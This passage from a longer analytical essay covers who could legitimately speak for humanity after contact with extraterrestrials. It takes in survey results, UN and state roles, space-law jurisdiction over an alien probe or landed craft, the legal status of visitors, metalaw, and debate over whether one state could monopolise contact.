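The British survey that Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned also asked people to imagine that scientists had received an unambiguous message from a distant planet, and to choose how to determine humanity's response. A team of scientists was the most popular choice, with 39%. Elected representatives got 15%, a planet-wide referendum 11% and a citizens' assembly 11%, while 23% did not know. The polling company Survation carried out the survey online from 2 to 5 September 2019 and weighted the results to match the population.

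In BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, Hatfield called it encouraging that the public seemed to trust scientists with a key role. That is a fair reading, but the question split the democratic vote among three options, which together drew 37%, almost as much as the scientists. Hatfield and Trueblood also acknowledge that the question separated the options artificially, since people they spoke to in person tended to want a combination. Some suggested leaving the decision to Sir David Attenborough or flipping a coin. An unnamed member of the House of Commons said only that they did not want the referendum.

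A larger survey let people support several options at once. *The global survey "Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence"* (Anton, Bohlander and Elliott, 2025) presents the first results of this study by researchers at Durham and St Andrews, which ran from July to October 2024 and received 6,515 valid responses from 88 countries. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed that each group should decide.

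| Who should decide | Whether to initiate contact | Whether to answer a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| A global referendum | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| International organisations such as the UN | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Individual scientists | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| National governments | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| Commercial enterprises | 16.0% | 15.4% |

Anton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not representative. About 55% of the respondents came from Germany and 75% were men. The questionnaire was available only in English, German, Spanish and French, though invitations also went out in Arabic and Chinese. About 60% of respondents believed that aliens had already visited Earth, so the survey probably attracted people with an unusual interest in the subject.

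The two surveys are loosely consistent. Few people in Britain made a referendum their first choice, but a majority of respondents to the international survey found one acceptable. Scientists acting as a group were a popular choice in both. Support for individual scientists was less than half the support for scientific associations, which weakens the case for a discoverer answering alone. These results don't authorise anyone to represent humanity. Most people have never had to think about the question, and their views might change quickly if a real signal arrived.

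### Crawford's case for stronger global institutions

Crawford argues that existing institutions are the problem. Decisions about alien life extend beyond any state's territory, so no single state has the political legitimacy to make them. He expects governments and their security services to override the scientists' voluntary rules after a real detection. He attributes the UN's weak record on climate change, pandemics and nuclear proliferation mainly to its member states' inability to agree.

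Crawford's *Who Speaks for Earth?* also raises a democratic objection, pointing out that the UN's decision-making bodies represent governments and that the world's citizens have no direct representation there. His remedies include an elected UN assembly and, eventually, a federal world government that would regulate space activities among other things. His later *Does the World Need a Government?* (Crawford, 2025), a summary of a two-day meeting in London, argues that humanity's survival will probably depend on stronger global institutions.

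Crawford concedes in his 2026 paper that nobody will rebuild world politics just in case we find aliens. He therefore bases his argument for doing so mostly on other dangers, and a better representative for first contact would be a side benefit.

Crawford's diagnosis is more convincing than the proposed remedy. If the UN is weak because its member governments cannot agree, creating a stronger body would require agreement from those same governments. Crawford accepts that people do not yet feel enough like one community for this, and hopes that the perspective of astrobiology, including photographs of Earth from space, will help. Such photographs have been available since 1968 and may have changed some minds, but they have not brought a world federation noticeably closer.

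The UN's record on climate change may also be a poor guide to how it would handle a reply. Cutting emissions costs governments a great deal every year, while not transmitting costs almost nothing, so governments that cannot agree on emissions might still agree not to reply. Agreeing on what to say would be harder, because a message would have to describe humanity, and some governments would object to whatever it included about religion, war or human rights.

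### Are states the only accountable representatives?

A defender of the present system would say that Crawford looks for legitimacy in the wrong place. Democratic governments face voters, courts and a hostile press. Other states can hold any government, democratic or not, responsible for breaking international law. A scientific association or a citizens' assembly would face much weaker consequences for a terrible decision. On this view, the world's governments, about two hundred of them, already represent humanity, and the sensible course is to make them negotiate.

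This is a good reason to keep governments involved but a weak reason to let one act alone, because a government is mostly accountable only to people within its borders. If the government of the country that hosts the telescope in Case A sent a reckless reply, its voters could remove it from office, but Kenyans could not, even if the reply put them in just as much danger. Many governments cannot be voted out even by their own citizens.

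Wright and colleagues warn that leaders have often presented their own interests as the national interest, when those interests served only the few who controlled a country's wealth or armed forces. The same could happen on a global scale if people confuse the interests of humanity with those of its most powerful members. Wright and colleagues still allow that humans may have some interests in common because they share a planet and a biological history.

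The warning applies to nearly every candidate. A Security Council decision to reply could look like a decision by humanity while mainly reflecting a bargain between five governments. Countries that can afford large telescopes dominate scientific associations. Even in the international survey on who should decide, most respondents were men, and more than half of all respondents came from Germany. A useful check is to ask who would lose from a proposed reply and whether they had any chance to object. For instance, a country with a space programme would see an offer to share the solar system's resources differently from a country without one.

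### Decades in Case A, hours in Case D

Speed matters least in Case A, where there would be time to hold citizens' assemblies in many countries and for the General Assembly to debate the results. The Assembly could then supply the missing authorisation by voting on a text and asking the Secretary-General to send it. The Security Council could order states to prevent rival transmissions. No single UN body passes all four tests, but this combination would come fairly close. If a permanent member vetoed the order, the Assembly's message would still have the best claim to represent humanity, but it might be one of many messages sent.

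Continuity is a harder problem. A single exchange would last about as long as the UN has existed. Secretaries-General serve five-year terms, so sixteen terms would pass before an answer arrived, and most of the people who chose the message would be dead. The Assembly would therefore need to assign the task to an office rather than a person. It would also have to avoid promises that later generations might not want to keep, since they could change the policy but not a message already sent.

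In Case D, a craft has landed in one state and somebody has to act within hours. That is too little time for a referendum or a citizens' assembly. The General Assembly can start an emergency session within 24 hours of a request, and the Security Council can meet faster than that, but neither would have anyone at the landing site, whereas the state's own government would.

Experience with COVID-19 suggests that the government would also want to keep control. Hatfield and Trueblood observe that politicians led the response to the pandemic. They knew of no government that handed lockdown decisions to an independent body, and the public showed little demand to vote on lockdowns. An alien landing would put even more pressure on leaders to take charge.

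The government could act quickly enough and could bind people on its own territory, but it would have no mandate from anyone else. That matters less when no one is claiming to represent humanity, as when a police officer clears the area or a doctor offers help to an injured visitor. A president who signed an agreement about future visits would be making that claim, and would need authority that only other states could give. Until they gave it, the government could fairly speak for itself, tell the visitors that it was doing so if communication was possible, and invite the Secretary-General to send observers.

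The UN General Assembly could decide in advance who should speak for humanity during the first few days, but it has never done so. As things stand, the visitors would probably talk first to whichever official reached them first, and they might have no reason to think that this person spoke for only one country.

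## Jurisdiction over alien objects and visitors

The craft in Case D lands inside a state, so the first official to reach the visitors would at least have a law to apply. The company in Case C has found an alien probe on an asteroid that no state governs, and nobody knows who owns the probe, if anyone does.

### Who controls the probe in Case C

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits national appropriation of outer space and celestial bodies, including "by means of use or occupation". The company's home state therefore cannot acquire the asteroid by landing there first or by guarding the probe for ten years. It is less clear whether the ban covers the probe. Article II is about places, and a movable object on the surface is not part of the asteroid in any ordinary sense. Gertz imagines a harder case, a probe that landed a billion years ago and burrowed into the rock for protection.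 The company could not take that probe without digging up some of the asteroid. But even if Article II did cover the probe, it would only bar states from claiming it and would not give anyone control of it.

Under Article VIII, which SSI's *SPS International Agreements* reproduces in full, a state keeps "jurisdiction and control" over an object on its registry while the object is in outer space or on a celestial body. An American rover on Mars therefore remains under American law. The alien probe is on no state's registry. The company's government could not simply add it, because the 1975 Registration Convention leaves registration to a launching state, meaning one that launched the object, arranged its launch or supplied the launch site. A lawyer might argue that lifting the probe off the asteroid counts as launching it, but the argument would be weak.

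Under another sentence of Article VIII, ownership of objects launched into outer space "is not affected by their presence in outer space" or by their return to Earth. The sentence does not mention a registry, so on a literal reading it would protect the makers' ownership of a probe they launched long ago. But the drafters were surely thinking of human satellites, and the sentence only preserves ownership that some legal system has already created. Nobody knows whether the makers had a concept of property. Article VIII also requires states to return stray objects to the state of registry, but an alien probe has no state of registry.

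The home state is left with jurisdiction over the humans. It can regulate the company and its registered lander, so it could order the company to stop drilling and punish it for refusing. This does not give the state jurisdiction over the probe. If another state's spacecraft carried the probe off while the company waited for permission to move it, the home state could complain of interference with its mission, but it would struggle to show that the other state had taken anything belonging to it.

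### Finders, salvors and miners

Gertz asks whether the first country, company or billionaire to retrieve a probe would own it, who would examine it first, and whether they should do so on the asteroid or on Earth. He points out that the scientists' rules of 2010 did not cover ownership. One option he raises is a treaty under which the probe would belong to all mankind and be managed by the UN Security Council or a research institution chosen in advance. Without such a treaty, lawyers would have to argue from analogies, and the obvious ones are maritime.

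Under the law of salvage, someone who rescues another person's property from danger at sea earns a reward but does not become the owner. This fits Case C badly, because a probe that has sat undisturbed for a million years is not obviously in danger and no owner will turn up to pay. The law of finds looks more promising for the company, since it lets a finder keep property that the owner has abandoned. The makers are almost certainly gone, on Crawford's numbers, but courts do not always infer abandonment from age. In 2000, a US appeals court held that Spain still owned two warships that had sunk off Virginia in 1750 and 1802, although Spain was there to object and the probe's makers almost certainly would not be. If the probe was the alien equivalent of a government ship, the company might still have to prove abandonment by a government it knows nothing about.

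Article 149 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a closer model for Gertz's idea of common ownership. It covers archaeological and historical objects on the deep seabed, outside any state's control. States must preserve or dispose of these objects for the benefit of mankind as a whole, while paying particular regard to the rights of the place they came from. The article does not apply in space, and even at sea it does not designate an institution to keep the objects.

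The company would probably prefer to rely on mining law. Since 2015, US law has allowed an American company that recovers a resource from an asteroid to own and sell it, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. Some lawyers think such laws conflict with Article II, but the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles for space exploration, state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

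Even if the Accords are right about ore, they may not help the company claim a probe. The US statute defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space" and gives water and minerals as examples. The company could argue that the metal in the probe is abiotic, but a permit to extract minerals does not normally entitle the holder to manufactured objects found among them. Another part of the Accords commits signatories to preserving historically significant landing sites, artefacts and "other evidence of activity on celestial bodies". The drafters had sites like the Apollo landing sites in mind, but the wording also fits an alien probe well.

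Under current law, nobody would have a title to the probe that every other state had to respect. Whoever physically held it would probably keep it, subject to their own government's laws. This makes Gertz's question of where to examine it more important. He notes that a probe might carry infectious organisms or be a deliberate trap, but that a laboratory on Earth could study it more thoroughly. Moving it to Earth would also put it inside one state's territory, where other states would have no right to see it. If the company examined the probe on the asteroid first, it could still bring it to Earth later.

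Gertz also asks whether the probe might deserve diplomatic immunity as an artificial life form and ambassador. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, diplomatic relations require mutual consent, and the receiving state must approve the head of a mission. An asteroid has no receiving state, and no one has presented credentials for the probe. As a courtesy, a government could still treat the probe like a diplomatic bag, which officials may not open. The law would not require this, but it would be a small burden for the first few months, and the company might be glad the probe was left unopened if it turned out to work.

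### The landing state's claim in Case D

The state where the craft lands has a much stronger position. International law gives each state sovereignty over its land, and Article 1 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation recognises its "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above. The landing state could send aircraft to meet the craft, close the area, and decide who may approach. No other government would have a right to send inspectors or soldiers.

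The Space Review's essay agrees that visitors without a political mission would come under the law of the place where they landed. In Ireland, this would be Irish law, including its asylum rules. The essay allows an exception if states collectively agree otherwise, which they have not done.

This first claim depends on where the craft is. No treaty fixes the altitude at which airspace ends, so governments could disagree about whether a craft hovering 90 kilometres up was in a state's airspace. If it landed on the high seas, no state would have territorial jurisdiction. The law of each arriving ship's flag state would cover that ship and its crew, but not the visitors. Jurisdiction in Antarctica would be hard to settle because seven states claim parts of it and most others do not recognise the claims.

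### Two American rules, one repealed and one proposed

NASA published *Extraterrestrial Exposure* (14 CFR 1211) on 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 left for the Moon, to guard the Earth against harmful contamination from returning crews and equipment. The regulation allowed NASA to quarantine people and property that had touched another celestial body, or had touched someone or something that had. A person who broke the quarantine risked a fine or up to a year in prison. Popular accounts sometimes claim that American law forbids people to meet aliens, and they are usually referring to this regulation. NASA cited Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as part of its legal basis, which shows how a vague treaty duty can become enforceable.

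The regulation applied only to NASA's own missions, so it would not have covered an alien craft that arrived on its own. It is also no longer in force. According to Fandom's wiki article *Extra Terrestrial Exposure Law*, NASA stopped enforcing it once the Apollo results suggested that lunar material was harmless, revoked it in 1977 and removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations in 1991. The text was still in the January 1991 edition, which may have helped the legend survive. Officials who wanted to quarantine a visitor today would have to use ordinary public health law.

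The second example, the UAP Disclosure Act, has never become law. It is mainly about releasing government records on UAP, but it also contains a claim to alien objects. Under the version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the federal government "shall exercise eminent domain" over recovered "technologies of unknown origin" and biological evidence of non-human intelligence that private persons or companies control. Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use. A review board of nine citizens would examine the material, "should it exist", and decide whether it met the definition beyond a reasonable doubt.

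Congress has considered versions of this clause several times. According to UAP Watch, the Senate passed one in 2023 in the annual defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators removed it that December. The Congressional Record's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Disclosure Act of 2025* (2025) shows that three senators, led by Chuck Schumer, filed the act again in July 2025. MeriTalk reported that the final version of that year's defence bill gave the Pentagon's UAP office three narrower tasks, including fuller briefings to Congress.

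The latest attempt began in the House of Representatives. The Office of Congressman Eric Burlison's *House Adopts Burlison Amendment Establishing UAP Disclosure Framework* (2026) announced on 22 July that the House had added the act to the 2027 defence bill. ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026) gives the vote on the whole bill as 216 to 212. *House Passes UFO Disclosure Bill by Four Votes* (2026), in the Israeli UFO magazine Aliens, applies that margin to the UFO measure in its headline. The article, dated 29 November, reports that the Senate never debated the amendment and that closed negotiations would decide its fate.

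If the clause became law and the company in Case C were American, the government could take the probe once the company had brought it under its control. The US Constitution would require the government to pay "just compensation", though a court would find the market price hard to determine. But the clause would only settle ownership between the company and the US government. China and Brazil would not have to accept that the United States owned the probe, and the clause would have no effect on a craft that landed in either country.

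Eminent domain also assumes that the thing taken is property, which is reasonable for a piece of metal. However, the 2025 Senate text defines non-human intelligence as any "sentient intelligent non-human lifeform", and its definition of past secret programmes includes the study of biological evidence of "living or deceased" examples. Congress probably did not intend to nationalise a living visitor, but the text covers a visitor's tissue samples without mentioning the visitor's rights. It therefore leaves open whether a living visitor could be treated as property.

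### What a visitor would be in law

In *First contact and the law*, Doak (2026) lists the possible legal rights of extraterrestrials among the questions current law leaves unresolved. *Metalaw and the Intrinsic Value of Extraterrestrial Organisms* says that international law is unclear on whether an alien organism would be protected and that US law does not answer the question. A court in Case D would have to fit the visitor into a legal category created for something else.

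| Legal standing | What would follow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Someone could own, seize or dismantle it | The visitor is alive or intelligent |
| Animal | Cruelty and quarantine laws would apply | Others could still own or kill it |
| Person | It could hold rights and go to court | Most rights laws have humans in mind |
| Diplomat | Police could not arrest it | Somebody must send it and the host must accept it |
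| State | It could make treaties as an equal | Human governments must recognise it |

Whether a visitor is classified as an individual, an animal or an article could matter within hours. Under the US public health statute, officials can detain individuals who may carry certain listed diseases, but they can destroy animals and articles that are a source of dangerous infection. If a visitor became ill, its classification might determine whether it received medical care.

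The Space Review's essay argues that the growing legal protection of animals leaves "no doubt" that intelligent aliens would enjoy rights equal to ours. Its best example is Sandra, an orangutan in Argentina to whom a court granted a remedy that normally protects people from arbitrary detention. Other courts have refused animals this remedy, including New York's highest court, which ruled against Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, in 2022. It is therefore quite uncertain how a judge would rule on an alien's rights without guidance from a legislature.

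A legislature could remove the doubt by making the visitor a legal person, since legal personhood has never been limited to human beings. Companies have it, and New Zealand's parliament gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017. Existing human rights law may also protect the visitor. Under Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, "no one" may be subjected to torture or, without free consent, to medical or scientific experiments. A lawyer for the visitor could argue that this wording is not limited to human beings. The government's lawyer would answer that the Covenant's preamble refers to the "human family" and that Article 6 gives the right to life to "every human being".

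The essay in The Space Review goes further and proposes giving visitors the same rights as foreign diplomats, except for conduct that seriously harms humans. This has a lot to recommend it as a temporary policy, because it would stop anxious local police from arresting a visitor whose behaviour they had misunderstood. But a state can expel a foreign diplomat who abuses immunity, and nobody knows whether the landing state could make an alien leave.

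Treating the visitors as a state would raise the question of whom they represent. A lone traveller may have no right to sign a treaty for its species, just as the official at the landing site has no right to sign one for humanity. The essay suggests that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would govern a pact with the visitors. The Convention covers treaties between states, though Article 3 recognises that agreements with other subjects of international law may also be binding. Human governments would first have to accept that the visitors, or the society behind them, were such a subject.

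### Less advanced, comparable or far more advanced

The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk starts with how intelligent and advanced the aliens are. If they are much less advanced than humans, they probably have no concept of law. We might then treat them as we treat animals, whose rights someone else has to argue for. If they are about as advanced as humans, they probably have something like law, and the two sides should look for a compromise on where each system applies. If they are far more advanced, he thinks "humanity is in trouble". Human law would apply only as far as the aliens let it, and people might become objects of the aliens' law.

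Visitors who can cross interstellar space are unlikely to belong in his first group, unless they did not build the craft that carries them. His third group looks the most likely for Case D. Human law would still matter then, because it would govern what the police, the army and souvenir hunters did.

A technically advanced civilisation also might not have a familiar kind of law. In *Joining the “Galactic Club”*, Bohlander considers a civilisation with a collective mind. Its members might have no use for individual rights, although one collective might well recognise the rights of another. Such visitors could find it strange for a human court to hear from each of them separately, however advanced their engineering.

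Bohlander mainly considers a peaceful offer, in which a network of civilisations invites humanity to join and share its technology on condition that humans adopt its laws. He uses the Covenant, which had 173 parties in 2019, as the nearest thing to a statement of what humans agree on, and asks which rights humans might give up in exchange.

Even in a public emergency, Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not let a state suspend the bans on torture and slavery. A government that handed over a few thousand citizens to aliens in return for a cure for cancer would break its obligations to those citizens. National courts could also resist. Bohlander describes how Germany's constitutional court accepted European law only on condition that it protected basic rights as well as the German constitution does, and a court could set the same condition for alien law.

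### Force and self-defence

If the visitors were hostile, the landing state would invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". The victim must be a UN member, but the article does not restrict who the attacker can be. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described the right more narrowly, as applying when one state attacks another.

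State practice has mostly moved towards a wider reading of Article 51, which allows self-defence against attackers that are not states. After a terrorist group carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence, and many governments have since used force against such groups on that basis. The wider reading has better support than the narrower one, so Article 51 can probably apply to an alien attacker that is not a state.

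In the simplest version of Case D, the landing state might not need Article 51, which is an exception to the Charter's ban on force between states. A government that fires at an alien craft on its own soil is not attacking another state. The article matters more when other countries get involved. An ally could help if the landing state declared that it was under attack and asked for assistance. A neighbour that bombed the craft without permission would be using force on the landing state's territory. It would have to argue that an attack had begun or was imminent and that the landing state was unable or unwilling to stop it, and many governments reject that argument even for terrorists.

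Landing without permission is not an armed attack, and self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. If a craft damaged a power line while landing, that would not justify firing a missile at it. The problem of the single mistaken sender is worse here, because several governments might have the craft within range, and a wrong guess by any one of them about its intentions could start a war for everyone.

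Bohlander (2022), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI) and Human Law*, asks whether the laws that humans made for wars among themselves would apply if humanity were fighting aliens to survive. Durham University's *Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence and Human Law* (2023), which introduces his book on the subject, describes a choice between showing the aliens the minimum decency that humans owe each other and immediately using humanity's most indiscriminate weapon.

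The Geneva Conventions mainly govern wars between the states that joined them. Under their common Article 2, they also bind those states towards an outside power that accepts and applies the rules. Aliens who treated human prisoners decently might qualify, if lawyers agreed to call them a power. The essay in The Space Review proposes applying the protections to aliens without discrimination and banning dangerous experiments on captives. This is partly in the hope that the aliens would treat human captives the same way, though they might not notice or care. A more selfish reason to keep a captive alive is that it may be the only one who can explain what the others want.

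The law is unsettled on whether extreme danger cancels these limits, even in conflicts between humans. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. Whatever the aliens' status, the people living near the landing site would still be protected, so a nuclear strike on the craft would have to be lawful with respect to them too.

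Bohlander thinks the laws of armed conflict may need to change, and suggests building on two projects that already study how those laws apply to human warfare in space. A senior US Army officer told him in 2020 that they knew of no American plan for first contact, but that any such plan would most likely be classified.

### Metalaw

Humans made all of these rules. Since the 1950s, some space lawyers have looked for principles, which they call metalaw, that could hold between humans and any other intelligent species. The American lawyer Andrew Haley started from the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they themselves would like to be treated, but he thought it would be dangerous between species. A human host might kill a visitor by offering it a warm, oxygen-rich room. Haley therefore proposed treating others as the others would wish to be treated.

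Fasan, who later wrote the IAA's account of its approach to COPUOS, turned this idea into eleven rules, roughly in order of importance:

1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to follow a rule if doing so would destroy it.
3. All intelligent species have equal rights in principle.
4. Each may determine its own affairs.
5. Each must avoid harming the others.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
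7. Each may defend itself against harm.
8. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. Species must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another species is an ethical duty, not a legal one.

The duties are ranked to settle conflicts between them. If the visitors in Case D could refuel only by releasing a gas poisonous to humans, the landing state could refuse to let them, because the duty to avoid harm ranks above the duty to help. If they would die without the fuel, the list gives much less guidance, since each side could claim that its own survival was at stake.

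Bohlander, in *Metalaw*, thinks the whole structure is weak. If each side must treat the other as the other wishes, neither may insist on its own wishes, and the two commands cancel each other. He adapts an example in which an alien ally wins a war and, by custom, enslaves and eats the losers. Haley's rule might require the humans to join in so as not to offend their ally. The humans would want to be excused, and the same rule would require the ally to excuse them. As a criticism of the rule in general, this seems too harsh, because the rule works well when the two sides' wishes are compatible. But when they clash, Bohlander is right that the rule does not settle who should give way, and there is no court to decide.

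The rule also depends on knowing what the other side wants. Humans cannot ask dolphins about ethics, even though the two species share a planet and much of their biology. Learning what the senders of a signal from 40 light-years away want might take generations. In Case D there may be only a few hours to learn what a visitor wants, and even the most sensible guess could be fatally wrong.

Even good communication might not be enough, because Fasan's list assumes that the other side has ideas such as a right, an agreement and a species that acts as one. Bohlander's collective minds might have no idea of a right, and humans arguably don't act as one species. Bohlander also objects more broadly that only humans have contributed to this supposedly universal law, so it remains a set of guesses based on one example.

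Equal rights are also harder to maintain when one side cannot punish the other for violating them. A far more advanced visitor would have little to fear from humans, and Bohlander warns against assuming that advanced beings must be kind. Human criminals are often highly intelligent, and the first aliens to arrive might be a rogue group that their own society would disown. Such a group might keep a treaty only as long as it wanted to.

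Bohlander concludes that a cosmic code is premature and that lawyers should work on how humans would behave, for which metalaw may still be a useful moral starting point. Some of Fasan's rules can serve this purpose without the aliens' agreement. A parliament could pass a law now requiring officials to treat any apparently intelligent visitor as a person until a court rules otherwise. The law would give the visitor a guardian to speak for it and forbid experiments without its consent. It would bind people in only one country, but it would work even if the visitor had no concept of law.

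## Whether one state could keep contact to itself

A law protecting alien visitors would not require a government to tell anyone that one had arrived, and a government that made contact might see a lot to gain from keeping every other country out. That would be hard with a radio signal, which reaches half the planet at once, but much easier with a probe or a craft.

### Why a state might try

In 2020, Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan published a paper in the journal Space Policy about what humans might do to each other after a detection. Wisian (2020), in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, summarised the argument for a wider audience, and Wright and colleagues restated it in detail before criticising it. It runs roughly as follows:

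1. Any aliens we detect will probably be far ahead of us, so even knowledge that is trivial to them might let one country dominate the others.
2. Only large, specialised facilities can exchange signals with another star. The world has about a dozen, few enough for a major power to control or destroy.
3. States pursue power when they think vital interests are at stake, and neither international law nor a scientists' protocol will do much to stop them.
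4. A powerful state may therefore try to keep its own access to the aliens and deny access to everyone else.
5. The attempt could start a war even if the message was worthless, because rivals would act on what they believed about it.

Wisian thinks this could lead to the first world war fought over information. He notes that a dozen observatories would be far fewer targets than the US-led coalition decided it had to destroy in Iraq. Traphagan told The Daily Beast (2022) that if a country refused to share what it had learned, its rivals might try to force the information out of it, and that it would be "rather naive" to think otherwise.

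Neither of them thinks this outcome is likely. Wisian told Cooper that it was only a possible scenario, but bad enough to plan for (*Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, 2022).

Their paper recommends that SETI researchers build relationships with local police, and it calls for perimeter security at observatories and protection for staff and their families. The models for these measures are nuclear power plants, biowarfare laboratories and American abortion clinics. According to Vice's *Scientists Are Gaming Out What Humanity Will Do If Aliens Make Contact*, the threats they had in mind included espionage, cyberattacks, air strikes and raids by extremists who could not accept that aliens exist.

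These measures do not fit the argument very well. A fence protects a telescope from outsiders, but the state most likely to monopolise a signal is the one where the telescope stands, and its officials would have access to the site. Wisian's own summary contains a better idea, which is to build international observatories with staff from several countries in the chain of command and a data feed that no member can interrupt.

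### Nine conditions

Wright and colleagues reply that a message could produce this kind of contest only if nine things were true at once:

1. It comes from one of the nearest stars.
2. It is an attempt to communicate.
3. Humans can understand it.
4. It is rich in information.
5. It is strong enough to carry that much information.
6. It is weak enough that only the largest telescopes can receive it.
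7. A few exchanges are enough to learn new physics.
8. The new physics leads to a technology that would let its owner dominate.
9. The technology is simple enough for humans to understand and build quickly.

They do not put probabilities on these conditions. As an illustration, if each condition had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all nine would hold in about one detection in 500. The real figure could be much lower, partly because some conditions make others less likely. For example, a signal strong enough to carry an encyclopaedia is unlikely to be so faint that only a few telescopes can read it.

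The last two conditions also conflict. Wright and colleagues imagine giving medieval scholars a textbook on nuclear weapons, which would have been useless to them without modern physics or engineering. A country could exploit an alien hint quickly only if it was already close to the breakthrough, and then its rivals would probably be close too, so any monopoly would be short. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, which mattered a great deal but did not give it control of the world.

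Wright and colleagues add that a country with an alien weapon would still have to fear other countries' nuclear missiles. This is less reassuring if the country learned how to stop missiles. They also allow for a few exceptions, such as fusion power or advanced AI, where humans may already know enough for alien help to give the recipient a large and lasting advantage.

### Cheap receivers and slow conversations

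The reply's technical argument is its strongest. A big radio telescope is expensive because it must point in many directions and cover a huge range of frequencies. Once astronomers know where a signal comes from and what frequency it uses, a listener needs only a receiver for that narrow band and a dish that can follow one point in the sky. Wright and colleagues put the cost at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on the signal. Many existing satellite dishes would do, and nobody could tell from outside what they were listening to. Wright told Vice that sending troops to the Green Bank observatory wouldn't accomplish anything.

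In Case A, the government hosting the telescope would therefore have to act before the team asked a foreign observatory to check the signal.

Wisian answered in Cooper's article that everything depends on how faint the signal is. That is true, but a rough calculation suggests that only a narrow range of signal strengths would give one state sole access. China's FAST, the largest single-dish telescope, uses a patch of its surface about 300 metres wide at any one time. The Green Bank telescope is 100 metres wide, so FAST collects about nine times as much of a signal. If the two were otherwise equal, a message that only FAST could read would have to fall within a ninefold range of strength, while the possible range covers many factors of ten. Even then, nine dishes the size of Green Bank's, working together, could collect as much of the signal as FAST.

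Haramia makes the related point that a smaller telescope can make up for its size by listening for longer. This works for a steady tone but less well for a message, because averaging a changing signal over time blurs the content unless the message repeats.

Distance also makes it hard for one state to keep the conversation to itself. The nearest star is about four light-years away, so a question and answer would take at least eight years. Most SETI targets are at least 200 light-years away, so an exchange with them would take at least 400 years. China built the FAST radio telescope in about five years, so a rival that was shut out could build its own before the first answer arrived.

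The delay would not matter, however, if the aliens sent everything at once without waiting for a question. In Cooper's article, Wright accepted that such a one-way "encyclopedia galactica" was the only kind of message that might allow a monopoly. He saw no reason to think such a message likely, since years of searching have found no bright beacons.

### What the reply leaves standing

Wisian and Traphagan responded to the criticism in interviews. Wisian told Vice that many of the points seemed valid but that some attacked a "straw man". He has a point, because showing that a disaster needs nine unlikely conditions does not refute someone who said only that it was possible. His main answer, in Cooper's article, was that perception drives events and "the actual facts are almost irrelevant". For example, a defence minister who has seen the film *Contact* may believe that a message holds world-changing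 secrets without checking whether any of the nine conditions hold.

Wright and colleagues agree that this kind of mistake is a real danger. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate* (2022) largely sided with them but credited the original paper for taking perceived advantage seriously.

Garrett has since pointed out that a state might monopolise the translation of a message even if every country had the recording. He expects states and companies to compete to decode a message if people come to believe that it contains useful knowledge. Other countries would have trouble finding out whether one of them had succeeded, especially as Garrett also expects fabricated decodings to spread faster than careful analysis. A false rumour that China had decoded engineering knowledge from the message could alarm the US government as much as a true one.

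Wright and colleagues also doubt that states would behave as the theory predicts. Scholars of power politics disagree about whether states want power for its own sake or mainly for security, and most accept that other motives matter too. A government that hid a detection would give up the credit for perhaps the greatest scientific discovery of modern times. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some states gave away vaccines and medical equipment to gain influence. These are good reasons to expect a government to announce a discovery, but weaker reasons to expect it to share what it learned, because it could announce the detection and still keep any translation of the message secret.

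Wright cites two false alarms as evidence that secrecy fails in practice. One is blc1, whose frequency and position ended up in the press. The other came in 2022, when a press release and a scientific paper publicised a candidate from FAST that astronomers at Berkeley had also worked on. Both examples show that information leaks easily from civilian SETI, but they are much weaker evidence about secrecy in general, because we would not know about a secret that had been kept.

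The former diplomat Michaud worries about detections outside civilian astronomy. He told Cooper that Russia or China might say nothing until they had extracted whatever was most useful, and that a Western intelligence agency that picked up a signal by accident might also stay silent. Its officials might not know what to do with the discovery, and announcing it could reveal what their equipment can detect. Wanting to protect that secret is an ordinary, believable motive, since it requires no plan to dominate the world.

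### Guards or open data

Wright and colleagues think guards could cause the conflict they are supposed to prevent. If soldiers suddenly appeared at Green Bank, foreign governments might conclude that its astronomers had found something. Securing every suitable dish would also be impossible, because there are thousands, and strict secrecy would damage a science that depends on visitors from all over the world.

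Wisian replied that he meant ordinary precautions, such as training for an armed attack and a contact in the local police. The two sides are closer here than their papers suggest, since Wright and colleagues also want protection for individual scientists, who could face harassment. Timing probably matters more than the number of guards, because an observatory's security improvements would attract little attention in a quiet year but would look like a cover-up a week after a rumour.

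Wright and colleagues propose making openness routine instead of relying on secrecy. Observatories would publish raw data as soon as technically possible, without an official deciding what to release. Breakthrough Listen already largely does this. Countries would place trusted researchers in each other's projects, and governments could turn these practices into norms or binding rules. Scientists would also brief officials in advance on what a detection would probably look like. The Antarctic Treaty offers a precedent for countries checking on each other, since its parties may send observers to inspect any station at any time.

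The system's main strength is that if data normally appeared every day, other scientists would notice when it stopped. But a power failure or a budget dispute could also interrupt the data, and a nervous rival might treat the gap as proof of a discovery. Resident foreign researchers would greatly reduce this risk, because they could report the actual cause. The system would not reveal Michaud's case of accidental detection by an intelligence agency, because the agency would never have published its data.

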